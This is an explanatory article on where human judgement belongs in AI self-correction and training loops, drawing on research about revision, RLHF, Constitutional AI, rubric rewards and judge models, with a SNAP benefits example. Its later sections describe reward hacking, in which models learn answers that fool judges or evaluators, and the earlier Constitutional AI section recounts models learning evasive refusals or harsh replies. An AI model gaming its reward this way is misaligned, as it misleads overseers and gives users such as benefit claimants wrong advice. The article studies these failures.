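# Where human judgement should sit in AI self-correction and refinement

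## What is a self-correction loop, and where can a person enter it?

A self-correction loop is a cycle in which an AI system produces an output, a model or a person criticises it, and the system revises it. Most such systems are large language models (LLMs), which generate text by predicting what words are likely to follow a prompt. Developers use the loop to improve a single answer, and they use similar loops to train the models. People can enter the loop at several points, from writing the rules for a good answer to checking a sample of answers months later.

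### The stages of the loop

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the research, divide the process into three stages. A model first writes an initial response. A feedback stage takes the question and the response and produces a critique, which is a statement of what is wrong. A refinement stage then takes all three texts and produces a new response. In notation close to that of *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), if $x$ is the question and $z^{(r)}$ is the draft at round $r$, then

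$$c^{(r)} = C(x, z^{(r)}), \qquad z^{(r+1)} = R(x, z^{(r)}, c^{(r)}),$$

where $C$ produces the critique and $R$ the revision. The designer also needs a rule for stopping. The loop may end after a fixed number of rounds, when the critique finds nothing left to fix, or when a score passes some threshold.

The same model can draft, criticise and rewrite, as in Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023). Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model has no outside feedback, tool result or correct answer to work from. Feedback can also come from a code interpreter that runs the program, a search engine, a second model or a person. The source matters because models often fail to locate their own errors, and if a critique shares the misconception behind the draft, the rewrite may only rephrase the mistake.

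Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), who trained models at OpenAI to write critiques, divide the loop more finely in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They treat checking a critique as a separate task from writing it and from acting on it. In one of their examples, a model describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention a video game, a further check confirms that this is fair, and the revised answer places the kingdom in Minecraft. The check is easy to leave out of a loop, but it suits a person well because confirming a reported bug takes less work than finding it.

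### Improving an answer and training a model

When the loop runs at the time of use, it changes one text and leaves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged. In training, the results of the loop change the weights and so affect every answer the model gives afterwards. Kamoi and colleagues use the word "self-correction" only for loops that run at the time of use, but the two kinds are closely related. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) discusses Self-Refine, which needs no additional training, alongside SCoRe, which trains a model to revise its answers over several turns.

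SCoRe uses reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Software can compute the reward for a verifiable task, such as a sum or a program with tests, but for other tasks a person or another model has to judge the output.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judgement comes from people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form in four steps. Paid annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. The developers combine the rankings where several people have judged the same output. They use the results to build a reward model, which can score any output, including ones no person has seen. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs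 that score well. Even here, the reward model, rather than a person, scores most of the outputs produced in training.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human annotators with a judge model, which scores or compares outputs. The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. In the first phase, a model drafts a response, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and the revised responses become training data. In the second phase, a model picks the better of two responses, and its picks supply the preferences for reinforcement learning. The researchers used no human labels for harmlessness, so human judgement about harm entered mainly through the written principles.

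A judge model can also score an output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes rubrics written for a particular prompt. A developer combines the scores for the separate criteria into one reward. Such rubrics make reinforcement learning possible in fields such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

### Five places for human judgement

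A person can set the standard, supply or check the critique, decide disputed points, approve the result, or audit a sample afterwards. A disputed point is a claim or verdict that models, judges or critics disagree on or are unsure about.

| Place | What the person sees | What the person decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The task, the governing rules, some typical cases | What a good answer must contain | Once, and again when the rules change |
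| Critique | A question and a draft, perhaps with a model's critique | What is wrong, or whether an alleged fault is real | Every round, or a share of them |
| Disputed points | One claim, with the evidence on each side | Which side is right | Only when a dispute arises |
| Approval | The finished answer | Whether to release, change or refuse it | Once per answer |
| Audit | A sample of finished cases, with their records | Whether each was right, and how common errors are | At intervals, on a small share |

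Questions about eligibility for a public benefit show how these differ. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food, and states administer it under intricate federal rules. Some states are already rolling out AI chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Code for America, a nonprofit, has developed a SNAP tool with Anthropic that answers caseworkers' questions about particular cases.

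Suppose that a full-time student asks such a system whether she can get SNAP. She has approval for a federal work-study job in the autumn term but no placement yet. According to the US Department of Agriculture's web page *Students*, people enrolled at least half-time in higher education generally qualify only if they meet an exemption. Exemptions include working 20 hours a week in paid employment and taking part in a state or federally financed work-study programme. The model's first draft states that she is ineligible because she works fewer than 20 hours a week. The critique is that the draft overlooks work-study, and the revision states that she may qualify.

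**Setting the standard.** Before the system answers anyone, SNAP specialists can write down what a correct answer to this type of question must include. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests models on 459 SNAP questions, uses such rubrics, with about seven criteria per question. SNAP policy experts validated the rubrics, and a judge model applies them. For the student's question, the criteria might require the answer to name the work-study exemption and not to say that the student must also work 20 hours. Work on this rubric affects every later answer that the judge scores with it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) favours a similar division of labour, in which people identify what matters and models match answers against it in bulk. It recommends that people act before the machine makes a suggestion, since people who start by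 correcting a model's judgement tend to stay close to it.

**Supplying or checking the critique.** A caseworker could read the first draft and note the missing exemption herself, or she could check a model's critique against the rules. Checking is quicker, and it guards against errors in the critique that would otherwise reach the answer. If the critique wrongly included a requirement that work-study students also work 20 hours, the revision would make a correct answer incorrect. The caseworker has to take part in each round she wants to influence.

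**Deciding disputed points.** A memo to state agencies, USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2024), gives three tests for the work-study exemption. A student must have approval for work study when she applies for SNAP, the approval must cover the school term, and she must "anticipate actually working" during it. This student's award letter settles the first two, but two judge models might well disagree on the third because she has no placement. Escalation means sending the case or the disputed point to a person instead of accepting the automatic verdict. That person can decide from the question, the few relevant facts (there is an award letter, and the student has not refused an assignment) and the text of the rule, without reading the whole answer.

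It also matters which person receives it. The memo leaves the meaning of "anticipate actually working" to each state's discretion. Coyne distinguishes three roles for an annotator's judgement: extending the designers' views to new cases, giving evidence about some fact, and settling with authority what the system should do. Any careful reader could judge whether the letter covers the autumn term, because that is a question of evidence, but deciding what counts as anticipating work takes authority. Coyne has in mind annotators who represent the wider population, whereas a state agency gets its standing from the regulations, but the distinction between evidence and authority still applies. A more capable judge model would not help decide what counts as anticipating work, because there is no correct answer until the state has chosen a policy. Once an official has decided, the ruling can be added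 to the rubric so that the same dispute need not come back.

**Approving the result.** A person reads the finished answer before the student does. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes nonprofit caseworkers who stand between a chatbot and the client. A caseworker who approves an answer is judging that the advice is sound. Eligibility workers in government agencies, who have more training on SNAP and fewer programmes to cover, decide whether to grant benefits. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, separates substantive review, in which the reviewer examines the evidence and reasoning, from ceremonial sign-off. Substantive review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the text is fluent. People also tend to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, which is known as automation bias.

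**Auditing a sample afterwards.** SNAP has long audited its human decisions. State reviewers pick cases at random each month, including those of households whose benefits the state denied, suspended or ended (USDA, *Who Are Quality Control Reviewers and Why Do They Review SNAP Cases?*). The reviewers interview people, ask for documents and may contact others to verify what they hear. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and USDA re-examines about half of them, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*. The audit produces both corrections and an error rate. USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, counting both overpayments and underpayments.

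An audit of the chatbot would draw on its past answers in the same way, and would have to include undisputed ones. If the drafting model, the critic and both judges all treated the 20-hour requirement as correct, there would be no dispute to escalate, but a random sample could still reveal the error. Judge models need auditing too. Evaluation teams commonly have people rate a test set to validate a judge, then discard the human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes keeping a planned subsample of these ratings and combining it with the judge's scores.

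A person can enter at the same five places in training. There, the standard is the list of principles or the rubric behind the reward, the disputed points are pairs of outputs that judges disagree about, and the person approves a new version of the model instead of a single answer.

### Why the place matters

Nobody can occupy all five places for every case. Britain's government ran two public pilots of a chatbot over 18 months, and Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 26,000 questions from more than 10,000 users. At five minutes each, reading the answers from the pilots alone would take one person about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

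The answers are also getting longer. Vals AI publishes a sample conversation that begins with a user asking, in one sentence, how long leftover SNAP benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The model's first reply has a summary, a table of the two expiry rules that federal law allows, notes on the state, phone numbers and a long list of sources. Someone approving this reply would have dozens of statements to check, but most of the practical uncertainty is about which of the two rules Missouri applies, and the model reported that it could not find out. According to the experts' notes for the question, benefits expire 274 days after issuance, whether or not the household uses the card. A person who knew Missouri's practice could have supplied this in a sentence.

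In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues argue that outputs grow longer and more complex with each generation of models, and that people judging them under time pressure make errors which training then builds into the system. Saunders and colleagues warn that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but have systematic flaws. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Scalable oversight methods help a weaker judge, such as a person, supervise a more capable model, and AI-written critiques are one such method.

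An error in a training loop can also spread well beyond where it began. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could select. The reward tended to favour outputs with creature words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy setting, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion outside that setting, and text mentioning the creatures then appeared in the training data of a later model, GPT-5.5. That model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions in its coding tool.

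Goblins are easy to notice, but a model that had learned a false rule about work study would give many students the same plausible wrong answer, and few of them would know enough to object. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts human feedback, which is noisy but has little bias, with AI feedback, which is consistent but can be consistently wrong. Combining many human judgements partly cancels out individual annotators' mistakes, whereas a judge model with a flawed principle applies it every time.

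Such errors do not always grow. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that small mistakes can amplify when developers repeatedly train a model on its own outputs, but that strong filtering, a variety of teacher models and some human data largely prevent the worst of this. He also finds that models now write most of the example answers used in training, while people remain essential for establishing ground truth and for work at the frontier of what models can do.

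## Can a model correct itself, or must someone point to the error?

Intrinsic self-correction is the easiest kind to run because nobody has to supply feedback. Models can now improve their own answers on some tasks, mainly those where answers are easy to check. On open-ended questions, they have improved little by rereading their own work, and far more when something outside the model identified what was missing.

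### The dispute over unaided revision

Self-Refine made the early case for unaided revision in 2023. In one of its tests, a model had to write a text using every concept on a list, and its score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after rounds of self-criticism. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and the Self-Refine revisions lowered the score to 75.1. Much of the original gain had come from the fuller instructions in the feedback prompt.

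Revision also lowered accuracy on reasoning problems. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the feedback prompt on two further models, and accuracy fell with every wording.

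Earlier studies had found improvements on the same problems, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The process ended as soon as the model got a problem right, so revision could never make a correct answer wrong. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. The help is greater on a multiple-choice test, because the model can infer from being asked to try again that its last choice was wrong.

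Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research published up to May 2024 and found that the bottleneck was writing good feedback, which models could not do reliably, although they could often act on it. They found no dependable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself worked for tasks in general, though it did work where an answer splits into parts the model can check separately. Training on large amounts of correction data also helped, as did reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program.

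Their survey also sets a fairness rule for such experiments: the first draft should be written with every resource available to the correction stage. A system that uses a search engine only to correct its draft breaks this rule, because it could have searched before writing. A system that runs its code and then repairs it does not break the rule, because it has nothing to run until the code is written.

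### Fixed answers minus broken answers

Revision can make a wrong answer right, and it can make a right answer wrong. If $A_0$ is accuracy before revision and $A_1$ is accuracy afterwards, then

$$A_1 - A_0 = f - b,$$

where $f$ is the share of all questions on which revision fixed a wrong answer and $b$ is the share on which it broke a right one. A small change in accuracy can therefore mean that the model left its answers alone, or that it changed a great many of them to no purpose.

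*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of answers fixed and the share broken by intrinsic self-correction in five models, most of them newer than those in the earlier dispute. In one set of problems, the model had to find a combination of true and false values that satisfied a list of logical constraints. Finding such a combination can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the constraints in turn. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, fixed 17.9% of the answers to these problems and broke none. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, it fixed 12.75% and broke 13.25%, a net loss of half a point that could easily be chance.

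| Model and test | Right at first (%) | Fixed (%) | Broken (%) | Right after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic constraints | 75.64 | 17.90 | 0.00 | 93.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.00 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.00 | 11.00 | 8.50 | 13.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, BBEH multiple choice | 42.00 | 15.50 | 9.75 | 47.75 |
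| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.00 | 4.00 | 2.93 | 85.07 |

Stav and colleagues tested Haiku on the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Its accuracy rose by 2.5 points after revision, but it had the right answer both before and after revision on only 2.5% of the questions. It changed most of its right answers to wrong ones and a slightly larger number of wrong answers to right ones, which looks more like guessing twice than correcting errors.

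A good first draft also makes revision riskier. Let $p$ be the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes and $q$ the fraction of right answers that it breaks. Then $f = (1 - A_0)p$ and $b = A_0 q$, so revision raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{q}{p} < \frac{1 - A_0}{A_0}.$$

A model that starts at 50% accuracy improves if it fixes a larger share of its wrong answers than it breaks of its right ones. At 95%, the share it fixes must be more than 19 times the share it breaks. On the BBEH questions, Haiku fixed about 20% of its wrong answers and broke 38% of its right ones. Gemini 3 Pro fixed 25% and broke only 3.5%, but its accuracy rose by only about one point because so many of its answers were already right.

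Revision improved the five models' combined results on every test that Stav and colleagues ran. The gains were largest on the kinds of BBEH problem that two judge models rated easiest to verify. But Haiku did worse at Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, after revising, because it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns whether or not the first one was good.

Revision may improve on a first draft without being the best use of the extra computing. Stav and colleagues did not compare it with other uses, but Huang and colleagues had already made that comparison for a related method, in which three copies of a model criticise one another. With nine responses in all, that method scored 83.0% on the school mathematics problems, while taking the most common answer from nine independent attempts scored 88.2%.

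### Telling a model what it missed

Most requests to a language model have no single right answer to check against. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests revision on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, science, and essay questions from the California bar exam and South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the response identified the central phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 judges each answer against the checklist, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Each of the 34 models tested gave a first answer and could then revise it up to four times.

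Without feedback, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from passing 29.5% of problems to passing 31.3%. Twenty of the 34 models scored slightly lower than they had at the start. The strict pass mark hides some progress, since an answer that goes from meeting six criteria to meeting nine still fails. But the models also often did little to revise their answers. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced about 70% less reasoning after the first turn and mostly confirmed what it had already written. Law was a partial exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points.

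The results were very different when the researchers told each model which criteria its last answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7%. Lee and colleagues write that most proprietary models and large open ones passed 90%, which is generous, since only 11 of the 34 models in their full results did. GPT-5 reached 79.0%, and the smallest model only 22.7%.

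In a third condition, the model received the whole checklist but no indication of which items it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8%. About 70% of the improvement from its unaided score to its score with full feedback therefore came from having the checklist, and the rest from feedback on which items it had failed. Much of the model's apparent inability to find errors was due to lacking the grading criteria. A rubric written by SNAP specialists can provide these criteria before anyone has read a draft.

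When the researchers showed models only half of the checklist, the models fixed the faults it covered but struggled with the others. A critic who points out half the problems should therefore not expect the model to find the rest.

For these critiques, GPT-4.1 rather than a person identified the criteria each answer had failed, and it then used the same checklist to score the revision. Models had also drafted most of the checklists from reference answers and the researchers had edited the drafts, so a criterion could give away part of the answer. The checklists seem sound, since experts with doctorates judged 96.1% of sampled items appropriate. But a caseworker or an editor would rarely produce a critique that was both complete and matched to the scoring criteria, so the figures above 90% are best read as what a model can do with nearly perfect feedback.

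Feedback from a weaker critic can be useless. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), six judge models critiqued other models' answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, and those models revised their answers up to nine times. For every judge, the outcome was on average worse than at least one of two simpler methods: keeping the first answer, or generating ten answers and letting the judge choose. These were small models by today's standards, and stronger critics may well do better. Still, the result suggests that adding a second model is not enough to improve answers. Its critique also has to be right, which matters even more when a judge model supplies the reward in training.

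### When a program can check the answer

Like the answer key in the earlier experiments, a reliable checker can identify the attempts that need more work and stop the loop when one succeeds, so that $q$ falls to zero. In mathematics, a program can do this without anybody knowing the solution in advance. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects it and reports the location of the error. A model can then revise and resubmit the proof without anyone reading the failed attempts.

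In November 2026, this arrangement produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Instead of a conventional paper, he released 17 million lines of Lean, which is too much for anyone to check by reading. Within a day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified the proof as correct, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists several independent checking programs that accepted it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a separately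 written checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he used his judgement to choose the approach. He set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Such guidance is not always necessary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

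People are harder to replace in confirming that the formal statement is what they meant to prove. Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, so a mistake in the statement itself can go unnoticed. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Zeta has no value at the point 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the library had assigned an arbitrary one there as a by-product of earlier choices. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis did not exclude this point. Had the assigned value been zero, the formal statement would have been false even if the real hypothesis is true, and a model could have produced a disproof that Lean accepted.

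The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg spotted the gap in a discussion on Twitter. The value turned out to be about −0.98, so the gap was harmless, and the version in Mathlib now excludes the point explicitly. An independent audit of Alpöge's files, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), confirmed that they use Mathlib's definition of zeta unaltered and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

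Buzzard gives a simpler case in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem asserts that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, while a mathematician who knows Lean can quickly see the mistake.

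The amount that people have to read varies greatly. For the Riemann hypothesis, they needed to trust one short statement and a set of definitions that experts had already examined. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

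### Experts criticise, a model revises

A financial briefing or a letter to a benefits claimant has no proof checker, so a person may have to supply the critique. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, describe a method used at Microsoft in which experts critique answers without having to write them. Finance professionals compared three AI-written answers to a question about a company side by side, chose the best, noted what they liked about it and suggested improvements. A model condensed the comments on each question into themes. A model then revised the answers and was told to check whether a suggested feature was already there before adding it. Each question took an expert less than five minutes, compared with an estimated two to four hours to write a good answer from scratch. In three weeks, 411 professionals supplied 3,853 critiques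 covering 520 questions.

The researchers also tried a version that used the experts' votes but not their comments. The model received the winning and losing answers and had to infer what made the winner better. Another 100 professionals then rated the original winners and both kinds of revision on a ten-point scale, without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87, the revisions based on written critiques 7.33 and those based on votes alone 7.29. Both kinds of revision were reliably better than the originals, but chance could easily explain the difference between them.

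Written comments did help in some cases. One question asked for T-Mobile US's average profit margin over five years, and all nine experts preferred an answer that set out the figures in a table. Their suggestions included putting the latest year first and adding a chart. The revision based on these comments scored 8.3, compared with 5.7 for the original and 7.8 for the revision based on votes. On another question, the model working from votes cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the model working from comments kept much of the padding. The comments were also short. Suggested improvements averaged 12 words, and nearly a third were blank or no longer than five words.

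The study did not include answers that a model revised without human input, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the experts. It does show that an expert's choice among drafts, which is quicker to give than an explanation, may be enough feedback for a capable model. The test used only the 50 questions on which experts had agreed most about the best answer, and explanations may be more necessary for questions that divide experts.

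Revision also made some good answers worse here. The original was the highest-rated version for 18 of the 50 questions, and originals that scored 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average when a model revised them. Part of that drop would appear even if revision changed nothing, because an unusually high average from about ten raters is probably due in part to a little luck. But Ling and colleagues also saw revisions restructure strong answers needlessly and blur their specific points, so they recommend revising only answers below some threshold of estimated quality. They advise against relying on the method where exact facts or figures matter, since the model can introduce errors as it rewrites. If an expert comments that a table is missing, the model will add one, but someone still has to check the numbers in it.

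## What happens when model judges replace human feedback in training?

Experts can supply a few thousand critiques within weeks, as they did in Microsoft's study, but a single training run can need more than a million scores, so developers often use a judge model for scoring. Models trained this way improve on many tasks, but they also learn which faults the judge misses. The reward can then keep rising while the quality of the answers stays the same or falls.

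### From written principles to AI preferences

*Constitutional AI* starts with a model that was trained with RLHF to be helpful but not trained to be harmless. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to list the ways in which its response was harmful, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then told it to remove the harmful content, and the new version advised against hacking. Each such pair of instructions expresses a principle. The researchers wrote 16 principles and ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, picking a principle at random for each round.

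They then fine-tuned a model that had learned only to predict text, training it further on the revisions from all four rounds. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the new model would stay useful. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced almost equally good revisions when asked for them directly, without a critique first. The request already specified the kind of fault to remove, much as the checklists in Lee and colleagues' experiments did.

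In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt. A feedback model saw the conversation, a principle for comparing responses, and the two responses labelled A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, so close comparisons counted for less than clear ones. When they let the feedback model reason in writing first, it was almost certain every time, and training on its judgements produced more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. These comparisons, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a single reward model, and the rest of the process matched RLHF.

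People no longer labelled harm, but they still supplied a good deal.

| Stage | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 42,496 attempts to provoke harmful answers; 135,296 prompts about ordinary tasks | 140,335 more provocations |
| Critique and revision | 16 principles and some worked examples | Four critiques and revisions per prompt |
| Preferences | 16 principles for comparing responses; 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness | 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness |
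| Evaluation | 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness | None in the main results |

In the evaluation, crowdworkers talked to the finished models and chose between their responses. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the model trained on AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. Part of the difference may come from a flaw in those labels. Crowdworkers in the earlier project had rewarded evasive responses, and the model had learned to answer sensitive questions with bare refusals. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which put the model trained on the older labels at a disadvantage.

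After too much training on AI feedback, the model became overly harsh with some users and offered others stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers noticed this in the outputs and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and recommended that a wider group develop them in future.

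### Rubrics as rewards, and models that judge themselves

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by what people must keep supplying as training continues. At the lowest level, people provide an answer or a judgement for every example. At the second level, people write criteria or label a batch of data once, and a model applies the result to any number of outputs. Anthropic's principles and most rubrics belong at this second level.

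A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" covers every prompt, whereas a rubric can list what one particular answer needs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each medical or scientific question its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that answer $y$ to question $x$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

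$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. That version did best overall, but the reasons for its scores are harder to trace.

One experiment used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 scores reached 23.9%. Training with rubrics raised this to 32.0% when a model wrote them without a reference answer, 35.9% when it wrote them from one, and 34.8% when people wrote them. An expert's reference answer may therefore be enough for a model to write a useful rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics for individual questions because it missed what each question required.

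In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test. The trained model may therefore have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, as well as to meet the physicians' criteria. A smaller improvement on multiple-choice science questions, up to 7% in relative terms, is less open to this doubt. Rubrics can also supplement a program that checks answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions whose final answers are right.

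Self-judging methods use even less human input. In Ou, Zheng and colleagues' *SERL* (2025), one model writes several answers to a prompt and compares them in pairs. Each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The model also earns a reward for each verdict that agrees with the overall ranking, which is meant to improve its judging. To reduce known biases, the researchers swapped the order of the answers in half the comparisons and counted only pairs of similar length. The method raised the win rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 52.4% to 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model picks the better answer.

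These gains show that a model can have some judging ability that it does not yet use when writing. But the reward for consistency does not depend on whether the verdicts are right. A model that always preferred the more confident answer would be perfectly consistent, and training would reinforce that preference.

### One training update, with numbers

Most of these experiments use the same algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and each answer's advantage is

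$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean and $s$ is the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each step keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the student who has been approved for work-study but has no placement. The rubric's two essential criteria are that the answer names the work-study exemption and that it does not tell her she must also work 20 hours. An important criterion is that it mentions she must expect to work during the term, and an optional one is that it explains where to apply. The weights add up to 3.0.

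| Answer | Correct score | Advantage | Score after the judge's mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: meets all four criteria | 1.00 | +1.25 | 1.00 | +1.02 |
| B: leaves out the need to expect work | 0.77 | +0.56 | 0.77 | +0.32 |
| C: as B, but adds the 20-hour requirement | 0.43 | −0.42 | 0.77 | +0.32 |
| D: tells her she is ineligible, and where to apply | 0.10 | −1.40 | 0.10 | −1.66 |

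With correct scores, the mean is 0.575 and the standard deviation is 0.340, so answer A's advantage is (1.00 − 0.575) / 0.340 = 1.25. If the judge overlooks the false requirement in answer C, C's advantage changes from −0.42 to +0.32, and the update makes the model more likely to give that answer. The mistake also reduces the advantages of the two better answers.

A judge that scores everything 0.1 too high does no harm here, because subtracting the mean removes the extra 0.1. Only the differences between the answers' scores matter, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify very small ones. If three answers score 0.70 and a fourth scores 0.72, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73, even if the judge gave it the extra 0.02 for a confident tone.

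*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the part that comes from bias. Random errors partly cancel out over many updates, but a bias towards long or flattering answers does not.

### When the judge accepts wrong answers

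School mathematics problems are a good place to observe this because a program can check each answer against the correct one, which the judge does not see. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (weights), on such problems. The judges were other language models, which were frozen (their parameters did not change). Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution and assessed whether the final answer was correct.

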